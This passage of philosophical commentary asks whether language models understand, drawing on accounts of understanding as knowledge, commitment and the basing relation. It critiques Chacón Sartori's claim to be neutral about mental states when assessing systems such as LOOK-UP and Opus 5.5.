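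It is less clear that people want to know about understanding in this limited sense. Robert Brandom argues that understanding involves nothing more. In his view, a student of mathematics should practise until she has mastered the inferences, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Queloz and Beckmann answer that competence is a matter of behaviour, whereas understanding is a matter of how someone's mind is organised, and that competence can come from things other than understanding. Achilles, for example, wins fights largely because he is strong and quick. Their definition therefore requires a mental model, which brings back the word "mental" that Chacón Sartori wanted to avoid. But the definition applies to any "cognitive system", and the representation that Freeborn requires might satisfy it.

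### Knowledge and reasons

Philosophers who think understanding is a kind of knowledge require belief as well as representation, because on the usual account a person can't know something she doesn't believe. If understanding why an engine stalled is a kind of knowledge, as Grimm holds, then a system without beliefs doesn't understand why the engine stalled, however well it does on the tests. Kvanvig denies that understanding is knowledge but still thinks it requires true beliefs.

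Elgin's view may be easier for a machine to satisfy, because she asks for a network of commitments, and people can commit to something without believing it. A physicist who assumes a frictionless plane doesn't believe that one exists. She relies on the assumption for some purposes and drops it for others, and a system could in principle do the same. But "commitment" usually suggests that someone is answerable for what she relies on, so a critic could say that meeting Elgin's requirement also takes a mind.

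The basing relation raises the same question about reasons. On a purely causal reading, a system acts on its explanation if the explanation affects the action. This reading is neutral about mental states but too weak. Suppose a very long explanation leaves a model no room to consider its options, so it picks the first one on the list. A shorter explanation would have changed its choice, but because of the explanation's length rather than its content.

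A better causal reading requires the action to follow what the explanation says. The experiments that swapped one written step for another tested for this. This reading excludes both the long explanation and the idle paragraph in the box, and it still doesn't require belief.

Some philosophers think basing requires more. Paul Boghossian holds that a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, and "taking" sounds a lot like believing. If basing requires this, a system can't act on its explanations without something close to a belief about its own reasons. Critics object that this condition would exclude animals and much of people's unconscious reasoning. Nicholas Shea avoids "taking" by distinguishing a network that has learned only that "killed the cat" tends to follow "curiosity" from one that applies the same procedure whatever the subject, as people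 do when they reason from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Researchers can test for a general procedure without deciding whether the system has beliefs. So basing can exclude the box and remain neutral about mental states only if Boghossian is wrong about what acting for a reason involves.

### Denying and granting

It is easier to stay neutral on whether understanding is a mental state when denying that a system understands than when granting it. If a system can't understand falling bodies without explanatory structure, then LOOK-UP, which has none, doesn't understand them. This conclusion requires only that the structure be necessary, so one can reach it without deciding whether understanding is a mental state. Similarly, one can tell that a three-sided shape isn't a square without knowing everything that makes a shape a square.

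Chacón Sartori's claim of neutrality largely fits what he did, since most of his conclusions are denials, but two things he says don't fit it. He describes the model's correct diagnoses in the network task as "knowing-that", which he defines as propositional knowledge, and on the usual account that requires belief. He also suggests that LLMs' explanations may be "pseudo-testimony", which resembles testimony but lacks the beliefs that normally justify accepting it. That would deny LLMs a mental state, and a neutral assessment should neither attribute nor deny mental states.

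He could easily fix both. He could say that the model printed a hypothesis that matched the measurements, instead of saying that it knew the gradients were unstable, and he could leave out the remark about testimony. The result for jacobi-2d would not change, because it depends only on what the model predicted and what happened to the cache misses.

The same repair doesn't work for his claim that his framework will provide the criteria for recognising genuine understanding if a future system combines coherence, grounding and basing. He allows that further conditions may turn out to be necessary, such as correcting oneself in response to feedback, so he could still decline to say that a system meeting all three understands. But if he did say that it understands, he would have to specify whether he meant only that it had passed his tests. Anyone can report that Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible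 design without having a view about minds, but an engineer who hears that it understands beams will probably take this to mean that it knows when one is about to collapse.
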